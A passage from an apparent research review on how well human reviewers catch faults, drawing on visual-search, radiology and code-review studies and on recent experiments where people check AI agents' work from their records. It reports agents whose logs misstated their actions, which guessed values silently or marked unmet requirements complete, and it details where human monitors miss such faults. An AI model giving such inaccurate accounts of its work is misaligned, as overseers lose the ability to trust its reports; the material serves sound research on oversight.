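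In the meta-analysis, expertise did not reliably change the effect, which appeared in radiologists and airport screeners as well as novices. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes how researchers slipped 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, in which half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in that session, and Peltier and Becker put the clinic miss rate as high as 30%.

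Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, interpret the mammography data as showing a fall in discriminability (d′) as well as a stricter criterion. That would be an exception to the pooled result, and it would be worrying because telling reviewers to be more suspicious can't restore discriminability alone.

People seem to track how rare each kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Agent faults could easily follow the same pattern. If 5% of runs are faulty but the faults are of fifty kinds, a reviewer will see the average kind once in a thousand runs.

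### Second faults and unexpected ones

Finding one target makes people more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the person reading the image is satisfied and stops looking. Donnelly and colleagues doubt that satisfaction explains much of the effect. They think it more likely that people go on to look for things that resemble the first target, and that keeping it in mind leaves less attention for the rest.

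A reviewer who spots a failed command in an agent log might then look for more failed commands and overlook a false statement in the closing message. Missing the second fault matters little if the only question is whether to reject the run, because one serious fault is enough, but it matters much more if someone fixes the first fault and then accepts the result without rereading it.

Objects that nobody is looking for are even harder to spot. In a famous demonstration of inattentional blindness, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Experts miss unexpected objects too. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a gorilla into a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla, although it was many times larger than a typical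 nodule, and most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

These radiologists were looking for nodules, and concentrating on them may have made them miss the gorilla. A reviewer without a checklist should have less of this problem, which is one of the better arguments for holistic inspection. But people rarely read without any expectation. Someone who opens a log to find out why the tests were slow has a target even without a checklist.

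Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, point out that most real misses are more ordinary. People often fail to report things they knew might be there, and perhaps 70% of the breast lesions that readers miss are visible once someone points to them. Radiology researchers use eye tracking to sort such misses into three groups. In a search error, the reader never looks near the target. In a recognition error, the reader looks at the target but doesn't notice it, and in a decision error, the reader studies it and dismisses it. When a reader has ten minutes for a 200-step log, search errors are probably the largest group because most of the steps go unread.

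### Making people look harder

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, but most have failed or only changed how readily people say a target is present. Making people wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect, nor does showing half of the image at a time. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that even using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Requiring reviewers to spend at least ten minutes on each run might therefore help less than one would expect.

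Another option is to add a second reader, but papers disagree about whether this helps. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments that Wolfe's group published in 2007 as showing that double reading reduces the effect. Becker and colleagues, and Chen and Howe, cite the same work as showing that it does not, because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

A second look helps less if it misses the same targets as the first, as with the software checks that Littlewood and colleagues modelled. Li and colleagues measured this overlap by showing students 300 displays of letters twice each, mixed together. With clear letters on a plain background, almost all the misses were random, so a second look would have caught most of them. When some targets were harder to see, people in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* missed the same target both times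 almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% against 6.8%). A second reviewer should therefore help with log entries that the first happened to skip, but much less with a subtle error that looks fine to both.

One change to the instructions eliminated the low-prevalence effect in an experiment. People picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But in a display without a target, the chosen item is always a false alarm, and the effect came back when another team added a second step in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was a target. The first step might still be worth using for agent runs. A reviewer could name the most suspicious thing in every log and then check it, which would at least stop them from giving up early, though it wouldn't fix an overly strict criterion.

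Pressuring people to search more carefully has mixed results. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that its members were missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. The group then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, with no reliable change in d′. When the researchers falsely told people that they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped with a letter search but not with mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers without deceiving anyone.

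Another option is to choose better searchers. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a set of tests that together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. Most of that predictive power came from how well the students did on the same search when half of the displays had a target. Those scores had a correlation of 0.67 with performance on rare targets, while no measure of memory, attention or personality exceeded 0.29. The weak results for those measures are consistent with studies of more than a thousand American airport security screeners, which found no test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. If the same holds for agent runs, a team could learn something about its reviewers from a short trial with many known faults, but little from a general aptitude test.

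### Seeded faults

If people miss targets because they have come to expect none, one remedy is to add some. Many countries require airports to do this through threat image projection, in which X-ray machines insert fictitious guns or explosives into images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they catch one, and those who fall below a monthly standard have to take more training. Detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Donnelly and colleagues mention a field study in which 4% of images contained a projected threat, which is rare but still far more common than real threats.

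Becker and colleagues ran four experiments on how seeding works. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among eleven Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the real ones, both when the extra displays came in one block and when they were scattered throughout and all contained a T. False alarms stayed around 2% or below. People also took slightly longer to decide there was no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

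In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the real displays. The researchers varied how many of the 50 seeds used each letter. The more seeds used a letter, the more the seeding helped people find it. When all the seeds used one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other.

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people. Seeding raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, though people examined about the same number of items before they gave up. Seeding changed where they looked. When most seeds were Os, their eyes went first to the Qs, which look like Os. They were less likely to miss the target by never looking at it, but no better at recognising it once they had looked.

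The fourth experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. Among 81 people, seeding improved detection with or without feedback, again mainly for the letter used in 80% of the seeds. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter could have been chance. The researchers concluded that seeds work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because it shows people the seeds they missed.

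Seeding does not always improve discriminability (d′). Chen and Howe compared two methods that used the same amount of labour. In one, two people read every image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image along with many extra ones containing known targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The second method produced a more lenient criterion but no convincing gain in d′. In Becker's experiments, false alarms were too rare to calculate d′, so the finding of more hits with no apparent downside may not carry over to harder searches, where there are more ways to make mistakes.

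This narrow benefit is a serious problem for reviewers who are supposed to notice faults nobody foresaw. If a team seeds its agent runs with weakened tests and false claims of success, its reviewers will probably get better at finding those faults. But a high hit rate on the seeds is little evidence that they would notice a shopping agent buying from an obviously dishonest seller. The experiments show that seeding may not help people find other targets, but they don't show that it makes people worse at finding them.

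More varied seeds might do better. In the 2007 experiments, people looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general, though nobody has shown this. Agent faults are a harder case because they may share no visible feature, only the fact that the requester would object to them.

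If someone can describe a fault well enough to plant it in a log, they can often write an automated check for it too. Planting such faults may therefore draw the reader's attention to what the automated checks already catch well, so that the reader finds more faults but few that the checks would have missed.

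## Studies of code review

Programmers have checked each other's code for about half a century, so there is plenty of evidence on how people judge a finished artifact. This evidence has little bearing on trajectories, because a reviewer sees what the author changed but seldom how the author got there. Most reviewers today read a whole change without a fixed list of questions, as in holistic inspection. Few experiments have put them under time pressure, so a reader with only ten minutes would probably do worse than the results below suggest.

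### From formal inspections to a look at the diff

IBM had used formal inspections for several years before Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* made them public in 1976. Fagan gave each participant a defined role and thought four people made a good team: a moderator, the author and two inspectors. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes four steps in an inspection: planning, finding defects, collecting them and correcting them. Inspectors read the code closely, and the team usually meets to decide which of their findings are real. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) also covered time estimates and the criteria for passing code or inspecting it again.

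Inspections catch between 20% and 93% of defects according to one source, and 57% on average according to another, both cited in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009).

Modern code review is much less demanding for the reviewer. A programmer submits a change, and a colleague reads the diff in a web tool when they have time, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for more work. There is no meeting, and usually no assigned role or checklist. The reviewer has to decide whether the change is good enough, rather than search a document for defects and record them as an inspector did in Fagan's system.

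Many changes get even less attention than that. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 939,011 merged pull requests from 182 software projects and found that only 43% had a reviewer. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that people had left review comments on only 12% of 219,476 pull requests in popular Java projects. Someone may have read some of the others carefully and had no comments, but the data don't show how many.

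### Free reading, checklists and scenarios

Researchers who study inspection compare three ways of reading. In free, or "ad hoc", reading, the inspector looks for faults however they like. In checklist reading, the inspector uses a list of questions. In scenario reading, each inspector follows a procedure for finding one class of fault, and different inspectors get different procedures. Free reading is the closest of the three to holistic inspection.

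The best-known comparison used requirements documents, which are written before a program and describe what it should do. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta had 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies repeat an experiment that 48 graduate students had already done. Working in teams of three, they inspected specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to compile its findings.

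Scenarios raised the professionals' detection rate from 21% to 38% and the students' from 35% to 51%. The professionals' 21% is the average for the two other methods. Free-reading teams found about 26% of the faults and checklist teams about 16%, a statistically significant difference. These averages come from only four team inspections per method, and the free readers had a general list of fault types. Still, the checklist didn't help. The meetings didn't help either, because teams dropped about as many real faults in them as they discovered.

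The advantage of scenarios has been hard to reproduce. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used materials from the original investigators and found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two student experiments that found no benefit, in which the students lacked experience of the subject and had too much to learn at once. They also cite a meta-analysis of five experiments that favoured scenarios overall, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

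In their own study, which is more relevant to code, sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom inspected modules of 375 to 915 lines from the company's running systems, into which a colleague had inserted typical defects. Each developer used a checklist on one module and a scenario on another. With scenarios, one member of each pair read as a code analyst and the other as a tester, and both had to produce something from the code, such as a diagram of which functions call which or a set of test cases. Pairs found more distinct defects with scenarios than with checklists, and spent less effort per defect.

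Part of that benefit may arise because two people with different jobs are less likely to miss the same things. A team could try this with agent runs by having one person read the diff as a future maintainer while another compares the closing message with the tool outputs. But scenario reading takes time and follows instructions, so its success is not evidence that a quick look works.

Akinola and Osofisan compared free reading with checklists for inspecting code. Twenty final-year students, ten per method, inspected a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. The researchers reported no significant difference, but they had grouped the students into imaginary teams and compared only four averages per method, which discards most of the information. The students' individual scores average 45.6% for free reading and 33.3% for the checklist. A standard t-test on those scores gives a p-value of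 about 0.005, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The free readers raised no more false alarms than the checklist group (about three per student in both), but they spent longer on the task, averaging 59 minutes compared with 42. Both groups found about one error every seven minutes, so the checklist's only harm may have been to make students feel finished sooner.

Experiments on checklists have had mixed results. Some with students favoured them, including one in which checklist users found more defects and reported half as many false positives. Laitenberger and colleagues note that checklists usually come from past defects, so they can draw readers' attention away from new kinds. Checklists also seldom explain how to answer their questions. Akinola and Osofisan quote the question "Is the inspected artifact correct?", which gives an inspector no more guidance than reading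 without a checklist.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers can also be told what to look for without being given a checklist. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested this in *Less is More* (2022) with 150 people, most of them professional developers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users of a web service. The researchers told them to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they were looking for faults that the tests had missed.

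The code contained two planted security flaws. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers learned to break long ago.

One group got no special instructions. A second group heard that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. A third got the same instructions and a 22-question checklist based on a popular security guide. A fourth got a checklist of only seven questions, all relevant to this code. The review page warned people in both checklist groups if they skipped a question.

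| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The last percentage appears as 61% in the paper, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

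In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers given a simple instruction to focus on security detected a vulnerability 54% of the time, about 4.4 times the 12% rate of reviewers without instructions. Braz and colleagues conclude that the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning detections divided by misses. The odds were 0.14 without instructions (8 detections and 58 misses) and 1.16 with the simple instruction (44 detections and 38 misses).

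Even 4.4 is an average of two very different effects. Detection of MD5 roughly tripled, while detection of the password leak rose fifteenfold, from 1 in 33 people to 19 in 41. The exact multiple for the leak means little because the baseline is one person, but the increase is far too large to be chance.

Reviewers' later comments help to explain the difference. Those who had no security instructions most often said they missed the leak because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure and readability of the code. Lack of knowledge was the most common explanation for missing MD5, both in this group and among people who were looking for security problems. An instruction can redirect reviewers' attention, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize an unsafe algorithm.

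The checklists produced no statistically significant improvement over the simple instruction. More than half of the people with the tailored checklist missed the password leak, even though the checklist covered it. Some reviewers said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after the review, while others said a question on it had made them go back and find a flaw. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For MD5, the difference between the tailored checklist and the simple instruction was 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of about −13 to +28.

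The experiment also does not show whether the instruction had drawbacks. The researchers analysed only the two planted flaws, so they did not measure false alarms, and some of the improvement could have come from reviewers being more ready to object to anything that looked like a security problem. They had removed other known defects from the code, so they could not tell whether people looking for security problems became worse at noticing ordinary bugs.

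### What reviewers find in practice

When reviewers choose what to look for, they mostly find maintainability defects, also called evolvability defects, such as duplicated code and misleading names. These defects make the code harder to work with later, but the program still does what it should, so ordinary tests pass. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Siy and others in which 75% of the defects found in code review were of this kind, and two other studies that also found that reviews emphasise maintainability.

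If tests cannot detect three quarters of what reviewers find, reviewers' catches overlap with a test suite's much less than their overall hit rate would suggest, and review adds more detections. In METR's small sample of agent-written code, changes that had passed their tests contained many faults outside core functionality, so agent-written code should also contain faults that tests miss and reviewers could find.

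But the 75% is maintainability problems' share of the defects that reviewers found, not the share of all maintainability problems that they caught. Reviewers could find three maintainability problems for every functional one because they are better at spotting them, because the code contains more of them, or because testing had already removed many of the functional defects. The figure also doesn't show how much each defect matters. One functional error that corrupts customers' data can easily do more harm than three badly named variables.

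### Reading speed and the size of the change

None of these experiments varied the time allowed for reading, so the evidence on speed is indirect. Akinola and Osofisan published each student's time and score. Among both the free readers and the checklist readers, students who took longer tended to find more, with correlations of about 0.56. With ten people per group, that estimate is very rough, and more diligent students might both read longer and read better.

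The students covered about 160 lines an hour with free reading and 220 with the checklist. At those rates, a reviewer would cover roughly 30 lines in ten minutes. Experienced reviewers may be faster, since the students were new to inspection. But even at these speeds, most of the students missed at least half of the planted errors.

Spending more time on a review probably helps people find some faults but not others. In the security experiment, people who spent longer were more likely to find the password leak, but time had no reliable relation to whether they noticed the use of MD5. This makes sense because a reader has to follow what the program does with an error to see the leak, but recognises MD5 on sight or not at all. In a study by Fregnan and colleagues, time spent on a review did not predict whether people found either of two ordinary bugs. A quick look should therefore work best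 for faults that an informed reader can recognise immediately.

The evidence that a change's size affects reviewers' attention is stronger than the evidence that it affects the results of review. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate is the same at every size, the odds of a comment on a file in a twelve-file change are about 40% of those in a two-file change. Reviewers who spent a fixed amount of time on each change would produce roughly this pattern.

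The evidence that larger changes let more bugs through is less clear. In the same data, more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files later needed what looked like a bug fix. The share was 35% for changes with ten files and more than 59% for those with more than twenty. The researchers suggest that small changes lack context and large ones overwhelm the reviewer. That is possible, but the data do not test it, and projects that make mid-sized changes may differ in other ways. These figures are not a good reason to tell agents to produce ten-file changes.

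### The first file and the last

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name partly determines when a reviewer gets to it. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a Java change of five short files as they normally would. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two for half the participants.

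According to a comment in one file, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug, a missing "break" statement, doubled the shipping cost to the United Kingdom. When its file came first, 26 of 50 people (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

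The researchers report the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the bug when it comes last. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) restates this as developers being 64% less likely to find it, but the detection rate fell by about 41%.

Each participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the two results can be combined. People found 57% of the bugs in first files and 40% of those in last files. Thirty-four people found only the bug in the first file, while 16 found only the one in the last. This is fairly good evidence of a position effect, though a smaller one than the discount bug alone would suggest.

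Participants also kept the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet about three quarters of them thought that position had not affected whether they found each bug. A reviewer's sense of having read evenly is therefore weak evidence that they did. Finding one bug made participants neither more nor less likely to find the other, so the experiment showed no sign of the "satisfaction of search" that radiologists worry about.

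The link between a file's position and missed bugs looks much weaker in field data. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 reviewed pull requests with at least two files each. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If a commit there touched the file and its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fail", they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug in the file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a later bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The overall correlation between position and later bugs was only about 0.02.

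The two results are closer than they look because they measure different things. The experiment measured how often people caught a bug that was certainly there, but most files in real changes probably have no bug. Suppose one file in ten contains a bug, and reviewers catch 57% of those in first files and 40% of those in last files. Then 4.3% of first files and 6.0% of last files would leave review with a bug. A 17-percentage-point difference in detection would therefore appear as a difference of only 1.7 points in the field record.

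By that estimate, the 4.8-point difference in the field is larger than one might expect, and some of it is probably unrelated to attention. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so comparing positions 1 and 30 also compares ordinary changes with huge ones. Alphabetical order also puts many test files near the end, and programmers who fix a bug often change a test too, which would mark the test file as buggy even if nothing was wrong with it.

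Other features of the field data could hide a real effect. The measure is crude because a later fix may concern a fault that was in the file long before the review, and random mislabelling of this kind makes true differences look smaller. Reviewers in the field also don't always follow the listed file order. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% of pull requests had comments in non-alphabetical order, and only 10.2% of the 1,355 developers in their own survey thought alphabetical order was best. The experiment used five files with few links between them, so participants had little reason to read them out of order.

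The experiment is the better evidence that a file's position affects what a reader catches, because the researchers chose the order and knew where the bugs were. The field study gives reason not to expect a better order to eliminate many bugs. A person with ten minutes for an agent's diff could still start with the file that matters most, since this takes no extra time.

Rahman and colleagues also found that files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after accounting for the number of files in the change. Commenting may still be useful, because difficult code attracts both comments and bugs, and the data can't show how many more bugs there would have been without the review. Many comments also concern style or clarity, and wouldn't be expected to prevent a malfunction. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how well a team's people review agent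 code.

### What a general look finds

The security and file-position experiments used similar code and online review pages, so it is reasonable to compare their results for people with no special instructions. These people found each of the two ordinary bugs about half the time, but MD5 only 21% of the time and the password leak 3% of the time.

One likely reason is that the ordinary bugs conflicted with something on the page. The comment about discounts stated a rule, and the code a few lines below broke it. Nothing on the page mentioned that passwords must stay out of error logs, so the reviewer had to know that already. The one person who noticed the leak without prompting worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about logging sensitive information.

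A reviewer who gives an agent's code a general look will therefore probably find awkward structure, many contradictions between what the code is said to do and what it does, and whatever past work has taught them to worry about. They will often miss requirements that nobody has mentioned recently, even if they would recognise a violation once someone pointed it out. In an earlier study by Braz and others, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after learning that the code contained one.

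The instruction to look for security problems helped with both flaws, although it named neither. Seeded faults gave a narrower benefit in the visual search experiments. Telling reviewers of agent runs to look for a broad kind of problem may therefore prepare them better than giving them a set of examples, but nobody has compared the two directly. Reviewers of agent code might look for anything that could expose data, or for any claim the agent did not back up.

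Readers who concentrate on one concern may miss everything else, as most of the radiologists missed the gorilla. But in one experiment, described by Fregnan and colleagues, this did not happen. Spadini and others showed reviewers an existing comment about a bug, expecting them to look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds. The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they didn't usually look for, but did not make them overlook the others.

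A cautious reviewer could first read the change without looking for anything in particular, write down anything that seems wrong, and then reread it with one or two broad concerns in mind. This order keeps those concerns from influencing what the reviewer notices on the first reading. None of the experiments here tested this approach, and a reviewer with only ten minutes would have to be very selective in the second reading.

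## Experiments in which reviewers check an agent's work from its record

An agent leaves a record of every step it took, which a code reviewer seldom has for a colleague's change. A few recent experiments have measured how well people use these records to catch mistakes. The samples are small, from 12 to 36 people, and in most of the tasks the reviewer had to decide whether a result was correct, which is a narrower question than whether anything is wrong with the run.

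The most detailed work is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its users a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

### Accepting a wrong result

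In the first study, people ran the agent on three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the completed attempts, one in nine went wrong when the task was to put a pizza in a shopping cart, and five in ten when it was to collect a recipe site's tuna appetizers. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

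These figures count failures of the person and the agent together, so they aren't miss rates. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

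In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The person believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes such mismatches as the most frequent agent error in an early user study. In one case, the agent's list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A reader who relies only on the agent's descriptions of its actions can therefore miss an error that is visible in a screenshot.

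Some people noticed a warning sign but disregarded it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought five was probably enough. The second case may not be a miss, since a fault is something the requester would object to.

### Three ways to summarize a run

In the second study, people looked at finished runs and decided whether the answer was right. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the first study. Everyone could open the full record, and the researchers also gave them one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited explanation justified the answer in a few sentences with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, marked the ones the agent had completed, and listed the agent's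 assumptions.

Each person judged three answers with each summary, two of them wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited explanation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

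The difference between the best and worst summaries is six answers. This difference may not be due to the summaries, because each one came with its own tasks and some tasks may have been harder. The scoring also differed, because reviewers who chose "insufficient information" got credit for a catch on both of the wrong answers that came with a cited explanation, but on only one of the two in each of the other conditions.

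The cited explanation probably did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the flowchart did. They caught more wrong answers with it but also rejected more right ones, and d′ was almost the same for the two summaries, about 1.0 and 1.1. The list of requirements and assumptions did better on both counts. But people spent about two minutes longer with it and went back to the full record more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited explanation), so some of the benefit may come from the extra reading.

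### Why a reasonable process misleads

When people accepted a wrong answer in this study, the most common justification was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable."

The aquarium task shows how a process like that can conceal an error. The agent has to look up the prices of the annual passes and the daily tickets, add up the tickets for one visit, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. Most people would do it the same way. If the agent can't find the ticket price for the five-year-old and uses a guess that is $5 too low, the saving over four visits comes out $20 too low, even though the plan and the arithmetic are right. On a flowchart, a box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

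The assumption about where the family lived is even harder to see. On the aquarium's website, visitors have to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent consistently treated the family as non-residents. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and when asked a nearly identical question about the museum, the agent consistently treated the family as residents. Either choice looks natural to someone who reads only that run. A reader has to realize that the agent made a choice, which is why participants liked seeing the assumptions listed.

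A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer because most wrong answers have one too. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with a right answer and 85% of runs with a wrong one. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 20% to about 18%. Participants gave it much more weight. Five people mentioned the process when they trusted a right answer, and six mentioned it when they accepted a wrong one.

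A missing step is much better evidence about an answer than a complete set of steps. In one task, the agent had to find hikes that several people with children had recommended. A reviewer correctly rejected the answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the people recommending a hike had children. Similarly, in the mammogram experiments, a bad first impression was more informative than the lack of one. Reviewers can reasonably reject a run because a necessary step is missing, but they should not accept one just because all the steps are there.

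### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Clicking a requirement showed the text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four answers and the plain record for the other four. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and took just under four on average.

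The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations.

| | Plain record | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

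The intervals are wide because there were only twelve people. Even the time saving could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they had only the plain record. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24 (54%). With the new display, people were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than about the ones they rejected (4.23).

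The display may have encouraged this false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green check mark. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Some errors were omissions, which a reader can miss even after confirming every statement in the record. In one task, the agent answered that no film met the criteria, although one did.

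Of all the conditions in these studies, the plain-record condition is closest to brief holistic inspection, because people had a whole run, a few minutes and no list of questions. But the 54% figure is probably too optimistic for routine review. Half of the answers were wrong, and people usually miss more faults when faults are rare. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves.

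Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different display. Fourteen people had up to five minutes for each of eight web tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of them. In one condition, participants had a step-by-step log and links to the pages the agent had visited. In the other, they also had live copies of the pages the answer depended on, with the relevant parts highlighted. They had to submit the right answer, not just notice that the agent's was wrong.

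When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer 61% of the time with the log and links and 68% with the live pages. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions. But with the live pages, correct answers took an average of 130 seconds instead of 168, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. A reviewer working that much faster could check over a quarter more runs in the same time, which is useful even if each review is no more accurate. However, a team might mistakenly decide from its reviewers' confidence that no further checks are necessary.

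### When a diagram does reveal the error

The flowchart did worst in the second study, but a diagram of the agent's steps helped reviewers in an experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues (*From Review to Reuse*, 2026). Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. They always had the chat and the agent's output. In half of the sessions, they also had the diagram and could open each step to see its input and output. They correctly judged that the task had failed in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and 15 of 23 with it.

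How much the graph helped depended on the error:

| Error | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The request mixed up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent read a list of old reviews but didn't use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

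In the first two cases, the error changed the shape of the graph. One participant noticed that the graph had branches for two spreadsheets instead of three. But the fictional place was a factual error within a step that belonged there, so the graph looked the same as it would have in a correct run. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the flowchart result. Diagrams help people see missing or misdirected steps, but can make a badly executed step look fine.

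Every run in this experiment contained an error, so it couldn't measure how often people flag correct runs. The graph may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good runs from bad.

Accuracy also varied with how people reviewed the runs. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One person who wrongly accepted a run explained that three CVs had gone in and three rows had come out, so it seemed to have worked. People chose their own approach, so the ones who compared sources may have been more careful. Comparing sources is still sensible, because many errors show up only as a mismatch between the request and what the agent did.

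### Defects that pass the checks

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring added detections. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions were correct, two had a defect that made the provided checks fail, and two had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

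People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. All 28 count as added detections, since the checks had passed all the functions with silent defects. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It was 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

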